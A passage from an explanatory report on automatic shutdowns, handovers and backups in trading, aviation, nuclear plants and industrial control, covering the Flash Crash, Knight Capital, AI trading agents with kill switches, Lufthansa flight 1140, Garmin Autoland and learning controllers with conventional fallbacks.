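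This is still only one event, and the price might have turned anyway once it was low enough to attract bargain hunters. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) favour more short pauses of this kind, with a coordinated reopening. They analysed records of individual E-mini trades and found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, by taking the last available contracts at a price just before it moved. Their work isn't an independent check on the official account, which relied partly on an early version of it. The cause is also more disputed than the official account suggests. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader based in Britain, with manipulation, including deceptive E-mini orders shortly before the crash, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

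### When every firm stops at once

The futures market was recovering by 2:46, but many individual stocks had not yet reached their lowest prices. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their programs to pause if prices moved too far. At about 2:45 many of those programs did so, and people had to decide whether to restart them.

In interviews, the firms told the regulators that they had to consider whether the price data was false, whether they were close to their limits on losses or holdings, and whether their computers were coping with the volume. Exchanges might also later cancel some of the day's trades, which would leave a firm that had bought shares and sold them on with only one of the two trades. Several firms feared that a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about had happened, because so many kinds of investment were falling together.

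Nobody could answer these reasonable questions in a minute. Some firms resumed trading at less favourable prices or in smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew completely. Other brokers, who usually filled small investors' orders themselves, began sending them to the public exchanges, which now had fewer buyers.

Sell orders kept arriving, including stop-loss orders triggered by the falling prices. Some were matched with "stub quotes", absurd prices that a dealer posts only to satisfy a rule that it must always quote a price. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, once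 people had checked their data and returned to the market.

Pausing was a sound fallback for each firm, but together the pauses removed the buyers while leaving the sellers in place. The CME's pause worked better, probably because it stopped and restarted buyers and sellers together. For any automatic stop, a designer in another field can ask who depends on the system and what they will do if it and others like it stop at the same time.

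Even an exchange acting alone can stop too little of the market. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a stock whose price was moving fast, but other exchanges carried on as normal. Some market participants told regulators that this calmed prices by giving buyers time to arrive. Others said it sent sell orders to exchanges with even fewer buyers. The preliminary official findings did not settle the dispute, but the later rules avoid the problem because they bind every exchange. From June 2010, a 10% move within five minutes stopped trading in a large company's stock across the United States. Today's price bands later replaced that rule.

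### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a single firm, Knight, failed for about 45 minutes to stop automated trading that needed to be halted. The SEC's order against Knight, which the firm accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes the fault in detail.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003. The firm wrote new code to replace it, for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors, and reused the software flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and no second person checked the work.

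When trading opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. Power Peg had originally counted the shares bought and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting Power Peg, so it no longer stopped. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 per order.

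The firm had been receiving warnings for an hour and a half. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the opening, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account that held trades the system could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account combined positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each had come from.

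Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. It was reasonable to suspect the most recent change, but removing it caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system. With one, they could have stopped the router before looking for the fault, so that a wrong guess would not have lost any money.

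### What an automatic limit would have changed

Knight lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute. By the time the orders stopped, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. On average, then, its unwanted position grew by about $2.5 million a second, and the final loss was about 7% of the total. If the position had grown at a steady pace and the loss had always been 7% of it, stopping earlier would have had these results:

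| When the orders stop | Unwanted position | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second (automatic limit of $2 million) | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| 20 seconds (automatic limit of $50 million) | $50 million | $3.5 million |
| 1 minute (a person reacts very quickly) | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes (a person investigates first) | $740 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes (what happened) | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

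The loss did not build up evenly. It probably grew more slowly while only one server was faulty and faster after the attempted repair. Small positions also move prices less than large ones, and part of the loss depended on the prices at which Knight later disposed of the shares. Most of this suggests the table overstates the loss in the first few minutes. But even if the position had grown at a tenth of the average pace, it would have passed $2 million in about 8 seconds, before anyone could have understood what was happening.

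A limit this tight might also stop the router on an ordinary day. Knight's router handled at least 1% of all trading in US shares, so a false stop would have affected many customers. The $50 million limit would have avoided much of that risk and still prevented over 99% of the loss.

Another check compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and the SEC faults Knight for not making this comparison. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has bought 1,100, something is wrong, whether or not the firm is near a position limit. This is the same idea as comparing the flow into a tank with the flow out.

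Knight already used automatic stops in one of its trading groups, whose strategies shut down when they lost too much. It had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when a desk traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

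If an automatic limit had stopped the orders, Knight's staff would still have had to decide what to do with the unwanted positions. After 20 seconds they would have had $50 million to sell off, which is routine for a firm of that size. By 45 minutes, the positions were worth billions of dollars and spread across 154 stocks. An automatic limit therefore also makes the handover that follows much easier.

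The market's halts are a poor substitute for a firm's own limit because they respond to price moves. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%. In many others, the price moved too little to trigger any price-based halt.

### Whether halts calm a market

Critics argue that a halt can cause the fall it is meant to stop. Suppose the S&P 500 is down 6% and trading will stop if it falls 7%. A fund that needs cash today has a reason to sell before it gets locked in, and its sales push the index closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

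China's experience in January 2016 is the usual example. Under new rules, a 5% fall in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall stopped it for the day. Both halts were triggered on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rules, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within about half an hour of opening. The authorities then suspended the scheme. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, so a rush to sell would have made sense. But investors were also worried about the economy and a falling currency, and two days of trading are not enough to separate the effect of an approaching halt from the effect of bad news.

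According to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*, the market-wide breaker in the United States stopped trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, having done so only once before, in October 1997. The index did not go on to reach the 13% threshold on any of the four days, so there was no runaway fall like the one in China. The halts did not reverse the decline either, since the market closed more than 7% down on three of the days. Spatt (2023), a former chief economist of the SEC, attributes the frequent halts in this period to volatility and the withdrawal of buyers and sellers, and asks whether closing markets is a good idea at all.

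Halting one security can also disrupt others that depend on it, much as firms' pauses did in 2010. On 24 August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held. A fund's price normally follows the value of its shares because dealers buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. When some of those shares are halted, dealers can't value the fund properly or complete the share side of the trade.

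In 2025, nearly nine in ten limit states ended within 15 seconds without a pause. This is somewhat reassuring, because it means a stock that touches its band usually doesn't stay there. But the figures don't show what prices would have done without a band, or whether traders had rushed towards it. To detect this magnet effect, researchers would have to check whether prices speed up as they approach a threshold, and compare them with equally large falls in markets that have none.

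The evidence best supports brief pauses that stop both buyers and sellers across all the markets concerned, and least supports long halts with thresholds close together, as in China. US regulators lowered the market-wide thresholds and shortened the halts after 2010, but Markets Media reported that Mary Jo White, then SEC chair, was still asking an advisory committee how to set them for different kinds of crisis.

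### AI agents that trade

Unlike these fixed-rule programs, an AI agent can choose for itself what to research, what to buy and when to sell. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. For example, according to the CFA Institute, Man Group has an agent that proposes trading ideas, writes code for them and tests them on past data.

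Amateurs may adopt AI trading agents faster than banks do. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded anything describes using an AI coding tool to build an agent that bets on prediction markets around the clock, without supervision. One project is little evidence about the whole market, but it does show that some agents will have no risk manager, so whoever accepts their orders has to enforce the limits. The US market access rule already takes this approach for shares by making brokers responsible for customers who direct their own trading.

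Breeden concludes in the speech that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". A person who needs 30 seconds to review an order can approve 120 an hour, so ten agents that each place one order a minute would need five reviewers working without breaks. Human approval remains feasible for rare decisions with large consequences, such as raising an agent's loss limit or letting it trade in a new market.

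Breeden instead suggests exploring safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. The danger is that many agents built on similar models may respond to the same news in the same way. The Bank of England is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to learn which features make agents follow one another.

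The crash of May 2010 suggests how such a switch could go wrong. If AI agents did much of the buying as well as the selling, switching off only the agents would remove most of the buyers and leave few to take the remaining sell orders. Briefly pausing all trading would avoid this. Regulators would also have to recognise the fault quickly. Knight's error was visible in a simple count of orders, but an agent that decides for itself what to buy has no customer orders to check its trades against. Limits on its holdings, losses and number of orders would still work, because they don't depend on knowing why it trades.

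The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record similar conclusions from the Bank's advisory group of banks, technology companies and academics. Members thought human approval may not be practical everywhere. They wanted clearly defined limits on what AI agents can do, with controls prepared in advance to contain a failure. One member suggested kill switches for AI tools that influence how large numbers of consumers behave. These are members' opinions, not Bank policy, and the minutes report no tests of the proposals.

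Automated trading can halt without anyone choosing to stop it. If many firms rent their AI from the same provider and the provider's service fails, all their agents could stop at once, and the disruption could spread within minutes. A firm can prepare by keeping its trading limits, and the tools it uses to cancel orders and sell its holdings, on systems that work without the provider.

Many professional traders doubt that agents will replace them soon. In a November news report, traders cited the risk of agents going rogue and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Senior bond traders had argued in June that their duties to clients must limit how far they automate (Barnes, 2026, *Buy-side traders say AI’s promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility*). Traders have an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion,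 but they also know parts of the job that a test on past prices leaves out.

Every halt also requires somebody to be available to decide what happens next. Karim Awenat, a head of trading at the investment company Invesco, complains in The TRADE's *Automation cannot replace human traders, experts stress* that firms have used automation as a reason to hire fewer people, especially juniors, and that trading desks are now understaffed. A desk with enough people for a normal day may have too few when a dozen programs stop in the same minute and each needs a decision. Firms could test this by halting several programs at once in an unannounced drill and timing how long staff take to work out what the firm holds and decide which programs to restart.

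## Backups for aircraft and plants when nobody can take over

A trading halt gives people time to decide what to do next. But on an aircraft or in a plant, a fault may develop too fast for anyone to handle, or the only person at the controls may be unconscious. The system then has to reach a safe state or switch to simpler automation. Which will work depends on how long the process can be left unattended afterwards.

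### How safe a safe state is

A Level 3 car that has stopped itself because its driver did not respond needs no further control, although another vehicle could still hit it.

A nuclear reactor can also shut down within seconds, but it still needs cooling. Radioactive fission products in the fuel keep releasing heat, at first around 6% of full power, then about 1% after an hour and 0.4% after a day. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 0.4% is 12 megawatts, enough to boil away about 19 tonnes of water an hour. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted. A reactor's safe state therefore depends on pumps, water and electricity as well as the shutdown.

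The closest thing an airliner in cruise has to a safe state is steady flight on autopilot, which lasts only until the fuel runs out. In August 2005 the cabin of Helios Airways flight 522 failed to pressurise and the pilots lost consciousness. The autopilot flew the programmed route to Athens and circled there, but nothing on the aircraft could land it without a pilot. It circled until the engines stopped, and all 121 people on board died.

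### Automatic shutdown in a plant

A safety instrumented system is a set of sensors, logic and valves, separate from the normal controls, that shuts down part of a plant when a measurement passes a limit. In a steam-heated tank, the normal controller adjusts one steam valve to keep the temperature steady. The safety system has its own temperature sensor and its own valve further up the steam pipe. If the controller freezes with its valve wide open, the safety system can still cut off the steam.

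A backup safety system works only if it shares as little as possible with the control system. At Lieberman's refinery tower in Texas, the controller and the alarm both failed because they relied on the same blocked connection. A safety system that relied on it would have failed too.

Engineers usually design automatic shutdown systems so that a loss of power triggers the shutdown. Air pressure holds a safety valve open against a spring, so the valve closes if the air supply fails or the shutdown system releases the air. Reactor trips often work the same way. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and when the protection system cuts the current, the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction. None of this requires a person to take over. Afterwards, people check that cooling is working, find the cause and decide when to reset the system.

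### False trips and restarts

A system that shuts down whenever something looks wrong will sometimes do so because a sensor has failed. Designers reduce these false trips by requiring sensors to agree. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of being unable to detect a real danger when it arises, and gives a false danger signal once in ten years. Suppose also that sensors fail independently and technicians repair a false signal within a day. The results are:

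| Arrangement | Real dangers missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | One in 10 years |
| Two sensors, either can trip the plant | 1 in 10,000 | One in 5 years |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 2 in 100 | One in about 18,000 years |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 3 in 10,000 | One in about 6,000 years |

Three sensors perform well on both measures, so two-out-of-three voting is common. The very long intervals in the table are unreliable because real sensors can fail together, as the speed probes did on Air France 447.

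The main cost of a false trip is lost production. A 1,000-megawatt power station that sells electricity at $50 a megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million of sales for each day it is shut. Stopping and restarting also wears out equipment by cooling and reheating it, and a chemical plant may have to discard product until its quality recovers. The restart is demanding and brings its own danger, because people often still do much of it by hand, as Bainbridge noted.

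### Lufthansa flight 1140

On 17 February 2024 an Airbus A321 with 205 people on board flew for about ten minutes with nobody supervising it. Spain's Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission, in *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024), reconstructed the events from the flight recorders. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet from Frankfurt to Seville when the captain left for the lavatory. The co-pilot, alone in the cockpit, had a seizure 36 seconds after the door closed.

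| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:31:30 | The cockpit door closes behind the captain. |
| 10:32:06 | The co-pilot's seizure begins. |
| 10:32:15 | The co-pilot unintentionally switches off one of the flight-control computers. |
| 10:32:19 | The co-pilot's foot presses hard on the right rudder pedal. |
| 10:34:51 | An air traffic controller starts calling the aircraft, three times in all, and gets no answer. |
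| 10:39:27 | The captain begins trying to get back in with the standard door code. |
| 10:41:52 | The captain uses the emergency code. |
| 10:42:04 | The captain enters the cockpit. |

The autopilot stayed on throughout and followed the planned route, including a turn. The push on the pedal rolled the aircraft by 5 degrees, and the autopilot corrected the roll. The captain diverted to Madrid and landed about 20 minutes after taking control.

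The margin was small, because the force on the pedal reached 488 newtons, roughly the weight of 50 kilograms, and disengaging the autopilot with the pedal takes between 450 and 500. The Spanish investigators found three other cases in a European database in which a pilot suddenly became incapacitated and unintentionally moved the controls. The autopilot disconnected in two of them. Each time, a second pilot was in the cockpit and took control immediately.

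On flight 1140, the captain didn't know for eight minutes that anything was wrong, and then needed more than two and a half minutes to get through the cockpit door. By comparison, Air France 447 was out of control within a minute of its autopilot disconnecting. The investigators of flight 1140 count the autopilot as a barrier that worked, but point out that nobody had certified it for flying the aircraft when no pilot can take over.

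The investigators also concluded that a second authorised person, usually a member of the cabin crew, could have recognised the seizure, raised the alarm and opened the door without knowing how to fly. Lufthansa had previously required a second person in the cockpit but dropped the rule after deciding that it did not make flights safer. The commission recommended that EASA tell airlines about the incident so they could reassess the risk of leaving one pilot alone. Such seizures are rare, at an estimated one in flight every four years for every 10,000 pilots, but having somebody step into the cockpit for a few minutes takes little effort.

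### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Some smaller aircraft now have automation that can land them. Garmin Autoland takes over when somebody presses a button, when the pilot has not touched anything for a certain time, or when the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts its intentions by radio, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Control passes from people to automation, the reverse of the usual handover.

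Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The system engaged automatically, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the plane there safely.

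The pilots were conscious the whole time. According to the aircraft's operator, they chose to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They monitored the system and were prepared to take back control if it malfunctioned. The operator also said the system is "binary (all-or-nothing)", so the pilots could not keep some of its functions and take over the rest.

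Autoland nevertheless broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, and the control tower treated the aircraft as unable to communicate. The mistake did no harm here, since controllers would have cleared other traffic out of the way anyway. But it could have misled rescuers, or left controllers unsure whom to believe if the pilots had later taken over. Autoland could have broadcast that it had activated after a loss of pressure and that the pilots' condition was unknown, which would have been accurate and just as useful.

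AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* quotes an FAA statement confirming that the system activated and the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control. The explanation of the crew's decision comes from the operator, which has an interest in defending it, but leaving a working system on in those conditions seems reasonable.

*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, and that this was still its only recorded activation in an emergency. By the method used earlier for small tests, one success rules out only a success rate below 5%, so confidence in the system has to come from certification and test flights. Autoland also needs a working aircraft, so it can back up a missing pilot but would be a poor backup for an autopilot that had disconnected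 because it had no reliable speed readings.

### Learning controllers with a conventional backup

Some learning systems in industry have conventional automation as a backup. Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which software learns from experience which actions earn the highest score. Designers can lower the score for unsafe actions, but *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling systems, notes that such penalties cannot guarantee safety at every step. A separate mechanism therefore has to check the learned controller and take over when necessary.

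Google's data centres were an early case. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes neural networks that chose new cooling settings every five minutes. A local control system checked the settings against its own limits before applying them. If the AI broke a safety constraint, control moved automatically and smoothly to a neutral state, and conventional rules were available as a backup.

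*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail about a later version, which cooled a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Control returned to the building's ordinary rule-based program if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. A person then had to switch the AI back on. Requiring a person at this step is sensible because it prevents a brief recovery from sending control back and forth between the two controllers.

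Some of the disengagements were false trips. The engineers had written limits that occasionally contradicted each other, which left the AI with no permitted action even though there was no danger. These trips did little harm because the backup, the ordinary program, carried on cooling the building. Everyone knew the backup worked because the researchers alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site to compare them. The AI used 9% less energy than the ordinary program at one site and 13% less at the other.

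A learned controller can also give up control before it breaks a limit. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) proposes this for local electricity networks. The software estimates how uncertain it is about each situation, and above a threshold it passes control to a conventional optimiser that calculates settings from the network's equations. The researchers test the learned controller on situations kept out of its training, then set the threshold to catch all but a small share of those it handles badly. With 200 such situations and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the threshold would miss about 10. This rate holds only for situations like those in the sample, and a stricter threshold would hand over more often when nothing was wrong.

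The longest-running case in a chemical plant is at ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a reinforcement-learning system made by Yokogawa controls a distillation column. Control Global's account of a 2026 conference talk, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, reports that the system has run for more than four years. Engineers trained it on a simulator, and for six months operators reviewed its suggestions and entered them by hand. The system then ran the column for 35 days without a manual take-over. The plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns remain active, and operators can stop the AI at any time. An ENEOS manager said that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Yokogawa sponsored the coverage, so the absence of reported problems is weaker evidence than an independent audit would be.

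The backup at Yokkaichi still depends on operators, because stopping the AI returns the column to manual adjustment. ENEOS chose this column because conventional control had never managed it well, and operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), a Yokogawa executive says that once the AI was running, the operator did not need to do anything. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the operators have missed well over 100,000 chances to practise in four years. Given Henry's results with students, a plant in this position has good reason to schedule manual practice or find a simple automatic setting that can hold the column steady.

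When a backup takes over, the operator on duty should get an alert that gives the cause, and the engineers who maintain the AI should get a record of every switch. An email is not enough if nobody reads it, as happened with 97 emails at Knight Capital. A silent switch is a form of masking, because the process looks normal while it has one fewer layer of protection. Neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues describe an alert to a particular person, and Luo's team discovered some sensor faults only by watching performance closely or noticing that the AI had dropped out.

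At Yokkaichi, control-room operators still receive the plant's alarms. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recounts that during the 35-day trial, several of them phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Their caution is understandable in a trial, but in an emergency the call would take up time, so operators need to know beforehand that they may stop the AI without asking.

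### Choosing between a shutdown and a handover

Where a process can shut down safely, the designer can compare costs. Suppose a shutdown costs $200,000 and a failed handover costs $50 million, while a successful handover costs nothing. If *p* is the chance that the handover fails, handing over costs *p* × $50 million on average. The two options cost the same when

*p* = 200,000 / 50,000,000 = 0.4%

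or one failure in 250.

| Chance that the handover fails | Average cost of handing over | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50,000 | Handover |
| 0.4% | $200,000 | No difference |
| 1% | $500,000 | Shutdown |
| 10% | $5 million | Shutdown |

The last row uses the failure rate engineers usually assume for an operator's response to an alarm. At that rate, handing over costs 25 times as much as shutting down.

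Switching to simpler automation may cost less than handing control to an operator or shutting the plant down. If a basic controller wastes $5,000 of energy before engineers fix the fault, and fails once in 10,000 uses at a cost of $50 million, its average cost is $10,000 per use. An airliner in cruise can't shut down, so the choice is between the pilots and a backup of this kind.

This calculation assumes that every request signals a real danger. If nine in ten are false alarms, and a late response to a false alarm does no harm, the break-even failure rate rises tenfold to 4%. This is the best argument for keeping a person in the decision, provided there is time to check. The calculation also assumes that shutting down is safe. If one shutdown and restart in 1,000 leads to a $50 million accident, each shutdown costs $250,000 on average, and the break-even rate rises to 0.5%.

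A harder problem is that nobody is likely to know the failure rate *p* accurately enough. A tester would need 748 successful handovers in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.4% fail. A designer with a few dozen simulator trials cannot tell whether the true rate is above or below the break-even point, and because the losses are so unequal, it is wiser to assume the rate is above it.

Averaging also counts one $50 million accident as equal to 250 shutdowns. But the accident is worse for a company that could not survive it, and for the people who might die in it. If the $50 million covers only equipment and lost production, the calculation leaves out possible deaths, which matter most.

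Finally, the sum covers a single event and leaves out how people react to repeated ones. A plant that shuts down every month loses $2.4 million a year, and its managers will be tempted to raise the limit or bypass the safety system. If most of those shutdowns are false, adding a third sensor is a much better use of the money.

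## Deciding which driving lessons apply in another field

Designers in other fields can more safely borrow a mechanism from the driving experiments than a number. For example, people lose awareness when they watch a system without controlling it, and this can happen wherever people do similar work, though the effect may be larger or smaller than in driving. Numbers such as the 10 seconds a Level 3 car normally waits for its driver rarely apply in another field, because they depend on the car, the road and the driver's task.

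### From pilots to drivers and back

Most of the published argument applies lessons from aviation to cars. *Lessons Lost*, seven articles from the US research organisation MITRE, summarises the research and accident analyses on airline automation from 1970 to 2000 for people who design automated vehicles. MITRE fears that this knowledge will disappear as engineers retire.

Aviation's history gives some support to the comparison with driving. As cockpits became more automated, manufacturers first explained the automation in longer manuals. The Boeing 727-200's manual had 342 pages in 1970, and the 757's had about 1,500 in 1983. Pilots still misjudged what the automation would do next. The US airline crash rate stayed level from 1983 to 1996, while advanced autopilots spread to about half the fleet. It fell around the time airlines began to teach crews how automation works and how people's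 attention drifts when they use it. The timing does not prove that the teaching caused the fall, but drivers of partly automated cars have so far received little more than longer manuals.

*Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) notes that the US road safety regulator has recommended learning from aviation, and criticises the regulator for not following its own advice.

Antonello De Galicia, a Jaguar Land Rover safety engineer who used to work at Airbus, told Bigelow that driving is "not comparable" to aviation. Frank Flemisch, a professor who has worked in both industries, wants carmakers to use aviation's lessons but adapt them. The researcher Alexander Meschtscherjakov says in scilog's *When the autopilot hands over to the human driver* that practising handovers is easier in aviation because flying is a profession, and he doubts that drivers will accept the same demands. These are good reasons not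 to copy an airline's training or reaction times, but they aren't evidence that a driver's attention drifts any less than a pilot's.

In *Driving aviation forward*, Banks, Plant and Stanton ask what aviation could learn from cars. They mainly suggest shared control, in which the person and the automation work on a task together, although they found little aviation research on it.

### What comparisons between fields have found

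Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation*, reviewed 74 studies: 41 on roads, 21 on aviation, nine on shipping and three on rail. They rated findings as transferable, potentially transferable or not transferable. A finding counted as transferable if at least two kinds of transport had produced similar results, or if researchers had studied it widely in one and saw no obvious reason why it should not hold elsewhere. The second criterion is rather generous, and Papadimitriou and colleagues call their ratings preliminary.

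The dangers of relying too much on automation were judged transferable to every kind of transport. The number of seconds drivers need to become aware of the traffic was judged only potentially transferable, because each field would have to adjust it to the time available.

Only road researchers had established clear measures of take-over time and quality. Some aviation experiments time pilots' responses, but their results are hard to compare with those from cars because the two fields lack shared definitions.

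Industrial control also covers more than one field. *Process industries versus discrete processing* (Müller and Oehm, 2018) compares chemical and similar plants with lines that make and pack separate items. On a packing line, operators can see the fault, stop the machine, clear the fault and restart. In one example, dust had made a conveyor belt slippery, and trays of yoghurt kept falling off until an operator wiped the belt with a wet sponge.

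A chemical process cannot pause, and the effects of an action show up late, so acting at the right moment matters more than acting fast. An operator who hears a noisy pump may suspect that gas bubbles are forming in it, but every remedy has a drawback. Slowing the pump reduces production, for example, and changing the mix of liquids may ruin the product. A response time measured on the packing line would badly mislead a designer working on the pump, even though plant operators run both.

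### Sharing control or trading it

A person and automation can trade control by doing the same task at different times, or share control by doing it at the same time. Trading control requires a handover. In a car with shared control, the automation can push gently on the steering wheel while the driver keeps hold of it and either follows the push or resists.

de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink set out the case for each as a debate. Abbink argues for sharing as long as drivers are responsible for catching the automation's mistakes, because they stay involved and can feel what it is trying to do. The most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had left the steering to the automation ran off the road.

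De Winter replies that sharing control brings little benefit in ordinary driving and keeps human error in the system. In one experiment, drivers with shared steering drove at 113 km/h, compared with 106 km/h for those without it. In another, the automation had to steer round a pedestrian. De Winter calculates that if the automation chose correctly in 99% of 1,000 emergencies, there would be about 10 collisions if it steered alone, 55 if it shared control and pushed hard on the wheel, and 228 if it shared control and pushed gently.

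The pedestrian experiment shows that a machine should act alone when there is no time for a person to help, which is an argument for an automatic fallback. The bend experiment instead tests whether a person can recover when the machine stops working, which is closer to a handover. Petermeijer's compromise is therefore sensible. It trades control where the setting is simple and the system can give long notice, and shares it where the system's limits are unclear. But the curves Petermeijer draws to support this are hypothetical.

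The term "shared control" also causes confusion. Banks and colleagues use a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 to show that shared control does not prevent over-trust. The car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. Under de Winter and colleagues' definition, however, that car was trading control, because it steered by itself while the driver was supposed to watch.

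This kind of physical sharing requires a control that the person and the automation can both move and sense, such as those in a cockpit. A trading program that sends orders within milliseconds has no such control, and neither does a valve that an operator sets from a screen. The nearest equivalent in a control room is software that proposes each action for the operator to approve. In the Idaho experiment, people who worked this way recovered from faults in less than half the time of those who had left everything to the automation.

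### Six lessons and where they apply

The table shows what makes each driving lesson work and whether the same mechanism exists elsewhere.

| Lesson | Mechanism in a car | Cockpit | Trading desk | Control room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn earlier | The driver can look around before acting | Yes, if the system can foresee its limit | Only before bad orders start to flow | Yes, but over minutes |
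| Plan for slow responders | Response times have a long tail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warn through several senses | Sound or vibration reaches a driver who is looking elsewhere | Yes, until alarms compete | Probably | Yes, until alarms compete |
| Keep the person engaged | People who only watch lose awareness | Yes | For holdings, not for single orders | Probably, but experts disagree |
| Blend control gradually | The driver gets used to the steering while the automation still helps | Yes, when flying by hand | No | Rarely |
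| Provide a fallback that needs no person | The car stops itself if the driver is late | Partly, since an aircraft cannot stop | Yes, though the firm keeps its holdings | Usually |

### Warn earlier

Even within driving, no single number covers how long people need to become aware of a situation, because it depends on what they have to find out. In the studies that Papadimitriou and colleagues reviewed, inexperienced drivers needed about 8 seconds to become aware of hidden hazards, while more experienced, middle-aged drivers needed 4 to 6. In a laboratory study with traffic videos, the number of cars people could place correctly stopped rising after about 7 seconds of viewing, but they kept placing cars closer to their true positions until about 12 seconds. Their estimates of the cars' speeds did not level off in this way.

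Pilots can use early notice of ice in the same way, but no system can warn them of a sudden sensor failure. Plant operators need more time than drivers because they have to judge trends that respond late. At Knight Capital, the early error emails did not help because nobody treated them as alerts. Once a program is sending bad orders, a few seconds' notice is too little for a person to respond.

### Plan for slow responders

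Of the five lessons that depend on a person, this one transfers best because it does not rely on anything specific to cars. People in other fields can also be slow to respond, and some never respond because they do not notice the failure. In a ship simulator study that Papadimitriou and colleagues describe, the autopilot failed in a subtle way while deck officers were busy with a questionnaire. Five of the six officers with relevant training noticed, but only one of the six without it did. If training made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so the study only suggests that training helps. It does clearly show how an average can mislead, because a mean response time would cover only the six officers who noticed the failure and leave out the six who did not.

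An airliner's second pilot should make a late response less likely. If each pilot had a 5% chance of responding too late, and the two were independent, both would be late in only one of every 400 failures. But their responses are not independent, because the same confusing alarms reach both pilots, as they did on Air France 447. A designer should therefore time whole crews instead of multiplying the figures for individuals. I know of no comparable measurements of traders.

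### Warn through several senses

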